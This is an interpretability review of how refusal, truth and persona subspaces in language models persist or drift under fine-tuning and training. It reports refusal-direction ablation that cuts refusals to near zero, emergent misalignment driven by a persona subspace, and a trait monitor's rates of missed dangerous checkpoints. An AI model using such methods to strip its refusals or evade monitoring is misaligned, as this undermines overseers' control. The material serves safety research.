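If a frozen probe works on a new model version, the model still writes the variable, but later layers may no longer use it. For a small push of size ε along a unit direction v, the output changes by about

ε (g·v)

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Fine-tuning can bring g·v to zero without disturbing the probe, because later components may stop responding to v or new ones may cancel the response. It can also create a second route to the same output. The behaviour then no longer depends on v, even if pushing along v still has an effect.

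### The old direction in the new model

Patching the new model with the old model's subspace is one test for such changes. Ablation instead removes the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and steering adds a vector r:

h* = h − VVᵀh (ablation) and h* = h + αr (steering)

The columns of V are again the subspace's directions, and α sets the strength. Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on the subspace, and steering tests whether later layers respond to it. As with frozen patching, the comparisons are a refitted subspace and a random one with the same number of dimensions.

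Du and colleagues ran most of this test, though without the random control. They steered the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to switch its verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete switch). Across six sets of statements, the chat model's own truth direction scored 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's scored 0.66 to 0.90. The base model's direction therefore kept its effect on the output after fine-tuning, although it may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than truth.

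Refusal gave a different result. The table shows the refusal rates, in percent, of two fine-tuned versions of the model. Other developers fine-tuned Tulu from the same base as the chat model, so it is not an earlier stage of that model.

| Source of the direction | Tulu, harmful prompts, after ablation | Tulu, harmless prompts, after steering | Chat model, harmful prompts, after ablation | Chat model, harmless prompts, after steering |
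|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99 | 1 | 98 | 0 |
| Base model | 99 | 85 | 95 | 8 |
| Tulu | 79 | 100 | 36 | 98 |
| Chat model | not tested | not tested | 1 | 100 |

In the chat model, the base model's direction has almost no effect on refusal, while the chat model's own direction controls it nearly completely. In Tulu, steering with the base model's direction causes refusals, but ablating it doesn't prevent any. The ablation result is hard to interpret because ablating even Tulu's own direction only lowers refusals to 79%. The two fine-tuned versions seem to have more in common with each other than the chat model has with the base. Steering with the base model's direction may have failed in the chat model partly because Du and colleagues added each direction at the length it had in its source model, and the chat model may need a longer vector.

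### Swapping values between versions

A direct test of an interface is to have one version of a model write a value and another version read it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to entity tracking, or keeping track of which object is where. Each prompt puts seven objects into seven lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. Llama-7B answers correctly 66% of the time. Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic rather than on this task, reach 82%.

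The researchers first found a circuit in Llama-7B, a set of components that can do the task on its own. It consists of all the MLPs and 72 attention heads in four groups. Some heads compute the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, and later heads use it to retrieve the object's name. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output.

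| Model | Whole model correct | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Random circuit of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna (fine-tuned on conversations) | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The same attention heads accounted for most of the performance in every version. The heads that passed on positions in Llama-7B still did so after fine-tuning. Copying their outputs from another prompt made each model name the object at the other prompt's position. Goat and FLoat also used more heads. A new search found 175 in each model, a set that roughly included the original circuit.

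Prakash and colleagues then ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copied head outputs from the first into the second. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the name raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is a weak test of compatibility, since these heads act directly on the final answer. Copying the position signal also raised accuracy substantially, and this test is more informative because Llama-7B's own heads have to use a signal from the fine-tuned model. The patches replaced the heads' whole outputs, so they show that Llama-7B's heads can use the fine-tuned model's values but don't identify which directions carry them.

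Compatibility between a base model and its post-trained version may work in only one direction. Du and colleagues patched activations for factual statements between base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained model accepts the base model's format but may also produce one that the base model can't use.

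Steering vectors learned on one version of a model also often work on another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical performance when added at every layer, then swapped them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen and Llama models. Most swaps gave a useful share of the improvement that a model got from its own vectors.

### A persona that fine-tuning recruits

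Fine-tuning can also put an existing subspace to new use. A model trained on a narrow set of bad advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf ran identical responses through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Since the words were the same, the difference between the activations reflected the speaker's supposed character.

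For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The average squared cosine between the resulting subspaces was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. He then fixed the subspace and intervened at three points.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
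| Ablated only after fine-tuning | Removes 36.0% of the misalignment | −1.6% |
| Added to the original model, at the highest dose that left it coherent | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The first result is evidence that misalignment needs the subspace to form under this training recipe. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise. Its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Benign training still worked under the same ablation, so the model could still learn in general. Nadaf doesn't count the drop in score as independent evidence, because the scores for learning the bad advice and for misalignment come from the same ratings.

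The random control matches the persona subspace in number of dimensions, but not in how much of the activation those dimensions hold. A few random dimensions out of 5,120 hold on average well under 1% of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace may hold much more, so ablating it may remove other things too. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that intervening on one behaviour tends to change others more when their subspaces overlap. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Nadaf repeated the ablation without that shared part, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%. This rules out one side effect as the explanation for the drop, but not all of them.

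The third result is evidence that the subspace is sufficient to produce misaligned answers, and that the later layers responded to it before the bad training. It doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model produces such answers the same way, since steering can activate pathways that no prompt would. Separate evidence for a common mechanism comes from three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. Their activations moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

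Ablating the subspace after training, which is the relevant test for the fine-tuned model, removed only about a third of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf leaves open whether the rest arises through other pathways or the ablation is too weak. Refitting the subspace on the fine-tuned model and ablating it would help answer this. If that removed much more of the misalignment, the subspace's role would have partly moved to new directions.

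These results all come from one model that was already instruction-tuned. The persona subspace existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it existed before instruction tuning.

### Old features on new inputs

These tests follow one variable at a time. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison, because each one learns a whole dictionary of directions, called features. A common kind works in two steps:

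z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first step computes which features are active and how strongly, using TopK to keep only the k largest values. The second step rebuilds the activation from those features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec. If a dictionary trained on a base model also rebuilds the chat model's activations, the dictionary's directions are still enough to describe the chat model.

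Subspaces mostly do the same work after fine-tuning. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained share of variance by about 5%. Using the chat model's activations instead of the base model's added only another 2–3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text.

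Yet the two versions used the dictionary differently. The researchers selected the 13–17% of tokens where the versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. If each version had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. The researchers use the term "feature drift" for this change, in which the directions remain but respond to different inputs.

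Their test case is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by how much more active each one was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. From each list, they built the closest approximation to the chat model's refusal direction, then used each approximation to intervene on the chat model.

| Features ranked in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful prompts after ablation | Refusals of harmless prompts after steering |
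|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

So directions from the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, but harmful prompts did not activate most of them in the base model. Part of the gap between the rows may reflect how well each set approximates the refusal direction. Ablating a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is c removes c² of the average harmful–harmless difference along the refusal direction, which is 26% for the chat features and 12% for the base features. A fairer comparison would use sets with similar cosines, such as the best 16 chat features, which reach 0.37, and all 64 base features, which reach about the same.

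In this case, the inputs that activate the directions changed. The directions' effect on the output may predate the chat model, since earlier work cited by Du and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also causes refusals in its base model. If so, fine-tuning connects harmful requests to a response that already existed. Llama fits this account less well, because adding the Llama base model's own refusal direction made that model refuse 59% of harmless prompts. The direction fitted to harmful prompts therefore already had some control over refusal before fine-tuning.

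### What a high cosine can hide

After fine-tuning, activations can look almost unchanged while the active features differ. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, arithmetic, safety and tool calling. The feature dictionary came from the starting model. In layer 22, after training on 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the feature strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. After safety training, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

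Such a gap can arise in two ways. First, activations often share a large component that hardly varies between inputs, and this can dominate the cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although everything apart from the shared component has moved to a new direction. In that case, the autoencoder reveals a real change. Second, an autoencoder has thresholds, so a tiny change in the activation can switch a feature off. If a feature becomes active at 1, a fall in its input from 1.02 to 0.98 is enough. Both explanations are consistent with the two cosines. Adding random noise to the original activations until their cosine with the noiseless versions falls to 0.960 would show how much the features change through sensitivity to small changes alone.

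The change was also systematic. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the variation in how fine-tuning shifted the activations, depending on the task, compared with only 17–33% in layer 22. The update might therefore barely affect a subspace nearly perpendicular to the main direction in layer 7, but could change one close to it a lot.

Crosscoders compare two versions by learning one dictionary for both. Each feature has a single strength fⱼ on a given input, but a separate direction in each model:

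x̂_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) and x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, chat training seems to have created the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this can be an artefact of the crosscoder's own training. That training penalises active features, which can shrink the base direction to zero even when the base model has the feature, or leave other features to represent it. Replacing the penalty with a fixed budget of active features, as BatchTopK does, may reduce both problems.

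A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per input, shared by the base and chat models, so it can't describe a direction that exists in both but responds to harmful requests only in the chat model. It may list that direction as a new chat feature, whereas an autoencoder trained on the base model would show an existing feature that is now active on new inputs. Some of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning creates features or reuses them may therefore come from the choice of tool. Crosscoders can also find reuse. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model used.

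### Different training, different refusal

Fine-tuning the same base model in different ways can produce different refusal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. The first was supervised fine-tuning on good replies, the second added written reasoning before each decision, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

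Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in all three models, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. The components involved also differed. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal, with a normalised effect of −0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, the largest effect was +0.90, from the MLP in layer 31.

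The layers where steering worked best also changed. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering toward refusal in layers 22–26 reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in a set of later layers. After supervised fine-tuning, steering worked better in layers 27–31, but reduced successful attacks by only 8 points. Reusing one version's steering settings on the other could therefore mean steering the wrong layers.

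Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training objective, but ORPO also needed different training pairs, and the resulting models behaved differently. Attacks from one test succeeded against Gemma 31.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7.9% after training with reasoning and never after ORPO. Some variation in the components may be noise. When the researchers resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components had an average correlation of only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. Repeating each method with a new random seed would show how much its results vary between runs. The researchers also fitted a new direction to each model, so they didn't test whether one version's direction still controls another.

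Once the first stage of post-training has created a refusal direction, later stages may keep it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared released versions of OLMo, an open model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused, so ablation had almost no refusal to remove. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a direction that controls refusal, and it pointed nearly the same way as the final model's across layers. Ablating it had a much smaller effect at that stage than later, so the direction settled before it gained its full influence on behaviour.

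### Subspaces of weights

Some researchers look for safety in the weights instead of the activations. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because a change to a weight matrix also has directions. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream adds Wz, where z is its input. The amount it writes along v is

vᵀWz

The output of a weight matrix W along a direction v is vᵀWz, where z is the input to W. Fine-tuning can change this output by changing vᵀW or z. Freezing vᵀW therefore doesn't freeze the output along v, because updates to earlier layers can still change z.

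Nadaf, for example, blocked weight updates along the persona subspace in the matrices he was training, but left the activations free. Misalignment still formed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the block, which is consistent with the formula. This run trained fewer matrices than the one with ablated activations, so the two aren't perfectly matched.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, started from an edit to the weights. They weakened the refusal direction d in the matrices that write to the residual stream of five chat models. In the three Llama models they removed it completely, with the edit

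W′ = W − ddᵀW

The edit lowered the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After further supervised training on ordinary instruction data, of which about 0.1% were refusals, the rate rose to 61%. The length of dᵀW recovered by only about 1% of what the edit had removed, so the researchers conclude that refusal returned through other pathways.

That is plausible, but a small weight change could also restore the old signal. Suppose dᵀW originally had length 100 and a cosine of 0.01 with the pattern in z that distinguishes harmful prompts. It contributed 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the difference along d for each unit of that pattern. A new piece of length 1 that points exactly along the pattern would contribute just as much. The measure would show a recovery of 1%, although the signal had fully returned. Measuring the activations along d, or ablating d again after the training, would show which explanation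 is right. Glass and colleagues did neither and acknowledge that they haven't shown whether d still controls refusal. Bypassing is better established in earlier work on toxic language, which Du and colleagues summarise. Preference training left the vectors that promote toxicity in place, and the model learned many small offsets that avoided them.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* whether any weight subspace is specific to safety. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions of greatest change. They did the same for models they had trained only on safe replies. If these directions encoded safety, updates from later training on harmful replies should overlap with them more than updates from training on mathematics, but they did not. For both kinds of training, the share of the update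 inside the subspace simply grew with the subspace's size.

The researchers then kept only the part of each later update that lay inside the subspace. They report that this made mathematical training more useful and harmful training more harmful than keeping a random part of equal size, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general. The difference was small in some models. When they kept three quarters of the dimensions in Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. In a small Qwen model, one random control led to a slightly higher harmfulness score than the chosen subspace did.

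They also tested the subspace as a defence. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, they removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical accuracy, and removing random subspaces reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. This is strong evidence against filtering out harm by removing the largest directions of an alignment update. The largest directions need not include every safety-specific component, so a smaller one could still exist. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, only 0.3% of the weight change was in the part he identified with the persona.

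This evidence doesn't rule out a refusal direction in the activations. Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, reporting that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping linear regions. But two groups of prompts can vary along the same directions and still have different averages. A probe can then separate the groups even though their subspaces overlap completely, and ablating the difference between their averages can change what the model does. In the Llama chat model, this ablation reduced refusals from 98% to 1%.

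## How fast do subspaces move during training?

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how far a subspace has moved, but not when. A direction that ends up 30° from its starting point may have turned a little at every update, or turned sharply in the first ten updates and then stopped. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing checkpoints saved during a single run. The coordinates of these checkpoints are usually comparable because each one is trained from the one before it.

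Published speeds vary widely. One kind of subspace has changed almost completely after 100 updates, while some representations last orders of magnitude longer than the behaviour they supported. Much of the difference arises because researchers measured different things. A subspace of weight changes can rotate quickly while the activations keep moving in the same direction or hardly move.

### Updates that change direction within 100 steps

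In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) report the fastest movement, from an experiment on forgetting and recovery. They trained a transformer with about 500,000 parameters on four digit-sequence tasks: copying, reversing, sorting and modular addition. They then trained it on one task alone for 10,000 steps, until it had largely forgotten another. Finally, they retrained it on the original mixture for up to 100 steps, which restored part of the lost ability. Since the weight change from this retraining, the recovery displacement, was known to restore some of the ability, they could test which subspaces contain it.

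The main candidate was the task-gradient subspace. The gradient of a task's loss on one batch of examples is a direction in weight space, which has one axis per weight. Gradients from many batches of the same task varied mostly along two to eight directions, which together span the subspace. The subspace's overlap with its starting position fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17 during the 100 recovery steps. The starting and final subspaces had the same number of dimensions, so the drop reflects a change in orientation.

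Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko then repeated the procedure with LoRA adapters on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, in six runs with 50 recovery steps each.

| Subspace | Share of the recovery displacement inside it |
|---|---|
| First 10 recovery steps | about 77% |
| First 20 recovery steps | about 90% |
| Task gradients just before recovery | about 15% |
| Task gradients before the forgetting | about 2% |

Some of the 77% is automatic because the displacement includes the first ten steps. If all 50 steps were perpendicular and had the same length, the first ten would contain 20% of the displacement. The excess over 20% means that later steps largely reuse directions from the early ones, so the path is low-dimensional even though it leaves the subspace where it began.

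It's less clear that training has to leave the initial task-gradient subspace. In the small transformer, confining every update to that subspace lowered the recovered accuracy from 0.30 to 0.10. With the LoRA adapters, the same restriction hardly mattered. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for unrestricted training and 1.2 for training confined to the first ten recovery steps. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko draw no geometric conclusions from the LoRA version, because a restriction changes the path that training takes. Still, the adapters could evidently recover within the initial subspace, although ordinary training mostly moved outside it.

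Gradients can turn this much for a mundane reason. Suppose the loss depends on two weights as

L = ½(10a² + b²)

so that its gradient is (10a, b). At a = b = 1 the gradient is (10, 1), almost entirely along a. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves a but reduces b by only 5%. After ten steps the gradient is about (0.01, 0.60), almost entirely along b, and has turned by 83°. The loss function never changed. Training finished with the steep direction first, and the gradient then pointed to what remained. For any quadratic loss with a matrix of second derivatives H and learning rate η, the gradient after t steps is

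gₜ = (I − ηH)ᵗ g₀

which keeps its direction only if g₀ is an eigenvector of H, or more generally a combination of eigenvectors that all shrink at the same rate. A turning gradient subspace is therefore what we should expect of ordinary training.

### From a weight change to an activation change

To say anything about representations, we need the map from weights to activations. For a small weight change δθ, the activation h on input x changes by approximately

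δh ≈ J(x) δθ

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to every weight. Many different weight changes can give the same δh, and some give none. Take a unit that computes h = (a + b)x. Raising a by 0.1 and raising b by 0.1 are perpendicular moves in weight space, but both add 0.1x to the activation. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount moves the weights and leaves the activation where it was. Successive updates could therefore turn by 90° while the activation keeps moving the same way.

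Something like this may happen in the small transformer. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took weight changes from the subspace of the recovery path and compared the shift each one caused in the activations with the shift from the full recovery. The cosines were between 0.94 and 0.99 from the embedding to the last block, and 0.88 after the final normalisation. But they didn't fit a direction for any variable at successive checkpoints, so their results don't show how fast such a direction moves.

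Even a large shift in activations need not turn a subspace. If training moves the mean activation of one class by s₁ and that of the other by s₀, the difference between the means changes by

s₁ − s₀

If both class means shift by the same vector, the difference-of-means direction doesn't change. The shift can still make a fixed threshold fail, as happened with Shire and Kim's frozen probes.

A single gradient step can shift activations along an existing direction. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for one step on a task with true and false statements and averaged the resulting activation shift over prompts. They also built a steering vector from the difference between true and false statements in labelled prompts. The cosine similarity between the two vectors reached 0.58, an angle of 55°, in layers 19 and 20. Adding the averaged shift to the unmodified model's activations improved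 its accuracy by up to ten percentage points, about as much as the steering vector did. The step had changed a value in an existing subspace by moving activations partly along a direction that already affected later layers. Because the shift is averaged over prompts, it can't show whether the subspace itself rotated.

The agreement appeared only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³ it broke down because the step was too large for the linear approximation to hold. The evidence also comes from only one model and one task.

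### Behaviour changes first

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate behaviour from representation most clearly, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial language, so they knew which hidden variables each text contained. Each text starts as a single symbol. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two new ones, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules, like six ways of saying the same thing. No pair of symbols could come from two different parents, so each text had only one possible derivation.

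After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on texts that used only the remaining three. The model had nothing new to learn, and nothing in the training explicitly penalised the deleted rules. They then followed three measures:

- Behaviour was the share of rules in the model's own texts that came from the deleted set, which started near one half.
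- Representation was the similarity between the model's hidden states for two texts that differed only in whether one symbol used a kept or a deleted rule.
- Use in context was the model's loss when it had to continue a text containing deleted rules with a token that the kept rules allow.

The similarity is

q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)]

where x and x′ are the two texts, d is the number of coordinates and ĥ is the hidden state after scaling each coordinate to have mean 0 and spread 1. If the model treats the deleted rule as another way of writing the same symbol, q is near 1.

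Deleted rules soon disappeared from the model's texts, starting with those at the lowest level of the hierarchy. But q stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the model could still correctly interpret contexts written with the deleted rules. Then q and this ability deteriorated at about the same time. In the interval between, the hidden symbol kept part of its causal role. Deleted rules in the context still set its value, and later predictions still depended on it, but the model no longer used the deleted rules to express it.

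The two changes respond differently to the learning rate η. Adam makes each update roughly η in size. If successive updates push a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they push in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is about η√t. Reaching a distance D therefore takes

t ≈ D/η under a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² under random ones.

Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates η that spanned a factor of ten. The curves for behaviour coincided when plotted against ηt, and those for representation coincided when plotted against η²t. At a tenth of the learning rate, behaviour therefore takes ten times as long to change, and the representation takes a hundred times as long. This makes the decay of the old representation look like an accumulation of random updates. The researchers also removed a token from the loss once the model had made it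 sufficiently unlikely. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

Luo and colleagues also retrained checkpoints on the full set of rules. Checkpoints from between the two changes relearned the deleted rules in the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Checkpoints from after the representations had decayed kept this advantage only at the top level. This test used a single random seed.

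In natural language, even the slow change began early in fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate after about step 100, when the hidden states for real French sentences became more similar to those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. A hundred steps here is about 3.3 million tokens, which even a modest fine-tuning run can exceed. Results for English and Turkish were similar, but in two Qwen coding models the gap between these two changes appeared only in some cases.

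Like CKA, q might not register a rotation of the whole representation, because each value compares two hidden states from the same checkpoint. The researchers fitted new linear probes at each checkpoint, so the probes don't test for rotation either. In a linearised version of the network, which can't learn new features, the lowest-level rules began to disappear at the expected time but the higher-level ones took longer. This suggests that the real network adapted its hidden features during the fast stage, while q hardly changed.

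### Seven directions held fixed during fine-tuning

In larger models, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They took the difference between mean activations under system prompts for and against each trait, using four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They did this once, before fine-tuning, and kept the seven directions fixed. Every ten steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction:

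Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at step k and d is the trait direction. This measures changes in value along old directions. To find out whether the directions turned, the researchers would have had to extract them again at later checkpoints.

The trait directions were extracted again from the original models, with no training in between, using fewer prompts. Directions from three of the five system prompts on each side had a mean cosine of 0.94 (20°) with the full versions. The minimum was 0.68 (47°), for power-seeking in Llama. The overlap in prompts between the subsets and the full set raises this agreement. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all the prompts instead, the mean cosine was 0.88 (28°). A trait direction would have to turn further than this before a comparison based on different prompts could count as evidence of drift.

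One combination of traits, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variation between fine-tuning runs in movement along the seven directions. Larger LoRA updates moved the models further in much the same direction, although these comparisons used only one seed per setting. The size of an update was set by its rank, which limits how many independent directions the weight correction can have. The patterns of movement at ranks 4 and 16 had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and those at ranks 16 and 128 had a similarity of 0.94. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128.

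Nghiem and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict a checkpoint's rate of misaligned answers from the seven values. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

| Test | AUC | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| New LoRA datasets | 0.989 | 1.8% |
| The same, with directions from paraphrased prompts | 0.984 | 8.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, with the monitor built for LoRA | 0.931 | 21.7% |

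In the last case, lowering the threshold after the fact reduced the misses to 8.9%, so the threshold accounted for much of the loss. The old directions stayed informative over these short runs, but the meaning of a given distance along them depended on the type of training.

In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its first alarm at the same checkpoint where the model's answers crossed the 6% mark. It was early in four runs and late in the other four. Values along the trait directions therefore moved at about the same time as behaviour, which fits the fast process in the experiments with artificial grammar.

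### When features form in pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already organised, whereas early in pretraining the structure that a subspace would belong to is still forming. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks this process by fitting crosscoders to several checkpoints at once, so that a feature can be identified as the same one even when its direction changes. It studies subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each.

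In Pythia-1B, the main transition took place between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, out of 286 billion. Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90%, and the middle-layer activations changed sharply. To see which features mattered when, the researchers estimated how much removing each feature would hurt the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint. They then divided each effect by the sum over the checkpoints:

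share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / Σ |effects at all checkpoints|

The shares for several features show how differently they can develop.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

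Some early features respond to word fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. The feature for "man" seems to lose its influence and then regain it. This change may be real, or another feature may have taken over its part of the description at 4 billion tokens. The crosscoders were trained with a penalty on active features, and this kind of penalty can make a feature look absent from one model when it is present. The shares also measure only how important a feature was, not how far its direction turned.

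A model's activations can keep changing after it has learned a task, so a stable test score doesn't show that they have settled. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept shifting until training ended at 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues found the same in BLOOM-1B after 55 billion tokens.

The part of the model that reads a variable has its own schedule. The last reader in a language model is the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row w for each token and gives that token the score h · w, where h is the final hidden state. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

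Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so a new answer can come from a new hidden state, a new readout or both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these by applying the readout of one checkpoint to the hidden states of another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 preferred "is". When the researchers applied the final readout to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. The state already held the number of the subject in a form that the finished readout could use.

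Linear probes confirmed that, during training, hidden states in two Pythia models encoded whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' own readouts expressed it. This suggests one possible reason why, as *Lagged Coupling* found, information becomes readable before it becomes causal. The component that uses the information may not have developed yet.

He and colleagues traced when the readout develops by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. They measured how far each feature's direction turned between neighbouring checkpoints and how quickly the feature grew or faded. In Pythia, these changes peaked together between about step 512 and step 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. This period falls within the transition that Bayazit and colleagues found in the middle layers. It also overlaps with the first thousand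 steps, when Pythia's most strongly coupled components form, according to Wang's connection map. A subspace from before this period has little chance of keeping its role, because many of the components that will use it don't yet work as they will later.

### What sets the speed

As in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the learning rate mattered in small models trained by He and colleagues. These models differed only in the learning rate of the readout, which was a quarter, one or four times the normal value. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and sooner express what the hidden states held, with little effect on the final loss. Although each setting had only one run, the result means two parts of a network can settle at different times because of an optimiser setting, even when they see the same data.

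Weight decay with a coefficient λ moves the weights substantially toward zero in about

1/(ηλ) steps

which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a coefficient of 0.1. Luo and colleagues found that decay hastened the loss of the old representations when this time was shorter than the time the random drift needed. A pull toward the pretrained weights had the opposite effect. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

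The speed also depends on how many weights are trained. Nghiem and colleagues found that movement along the main trait pattern built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off by step 10 with full fine-tuning, even though the learning rate for full fine-tuning was usually only a quarter as high. A step count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training method. The method also mattered for the models that Tsatsos set aside, which were trained by reinforcement learning alone and whose activations had hardly moved.

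Training data affects both how far a model moves and in which direction. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or cautious replies. In Llama, the cautious replies moved the activations 72% as far along the seven traits as the reckless ones did. Yet none of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the cautious replies, compared with 22% after training on the reckless ones. Long harmless training can also move a model far. An alarm based only on distance along the main pattern flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from harmless runs of 626 steps. An auditor therefore can't determine from the total distance whether anything important has changed.

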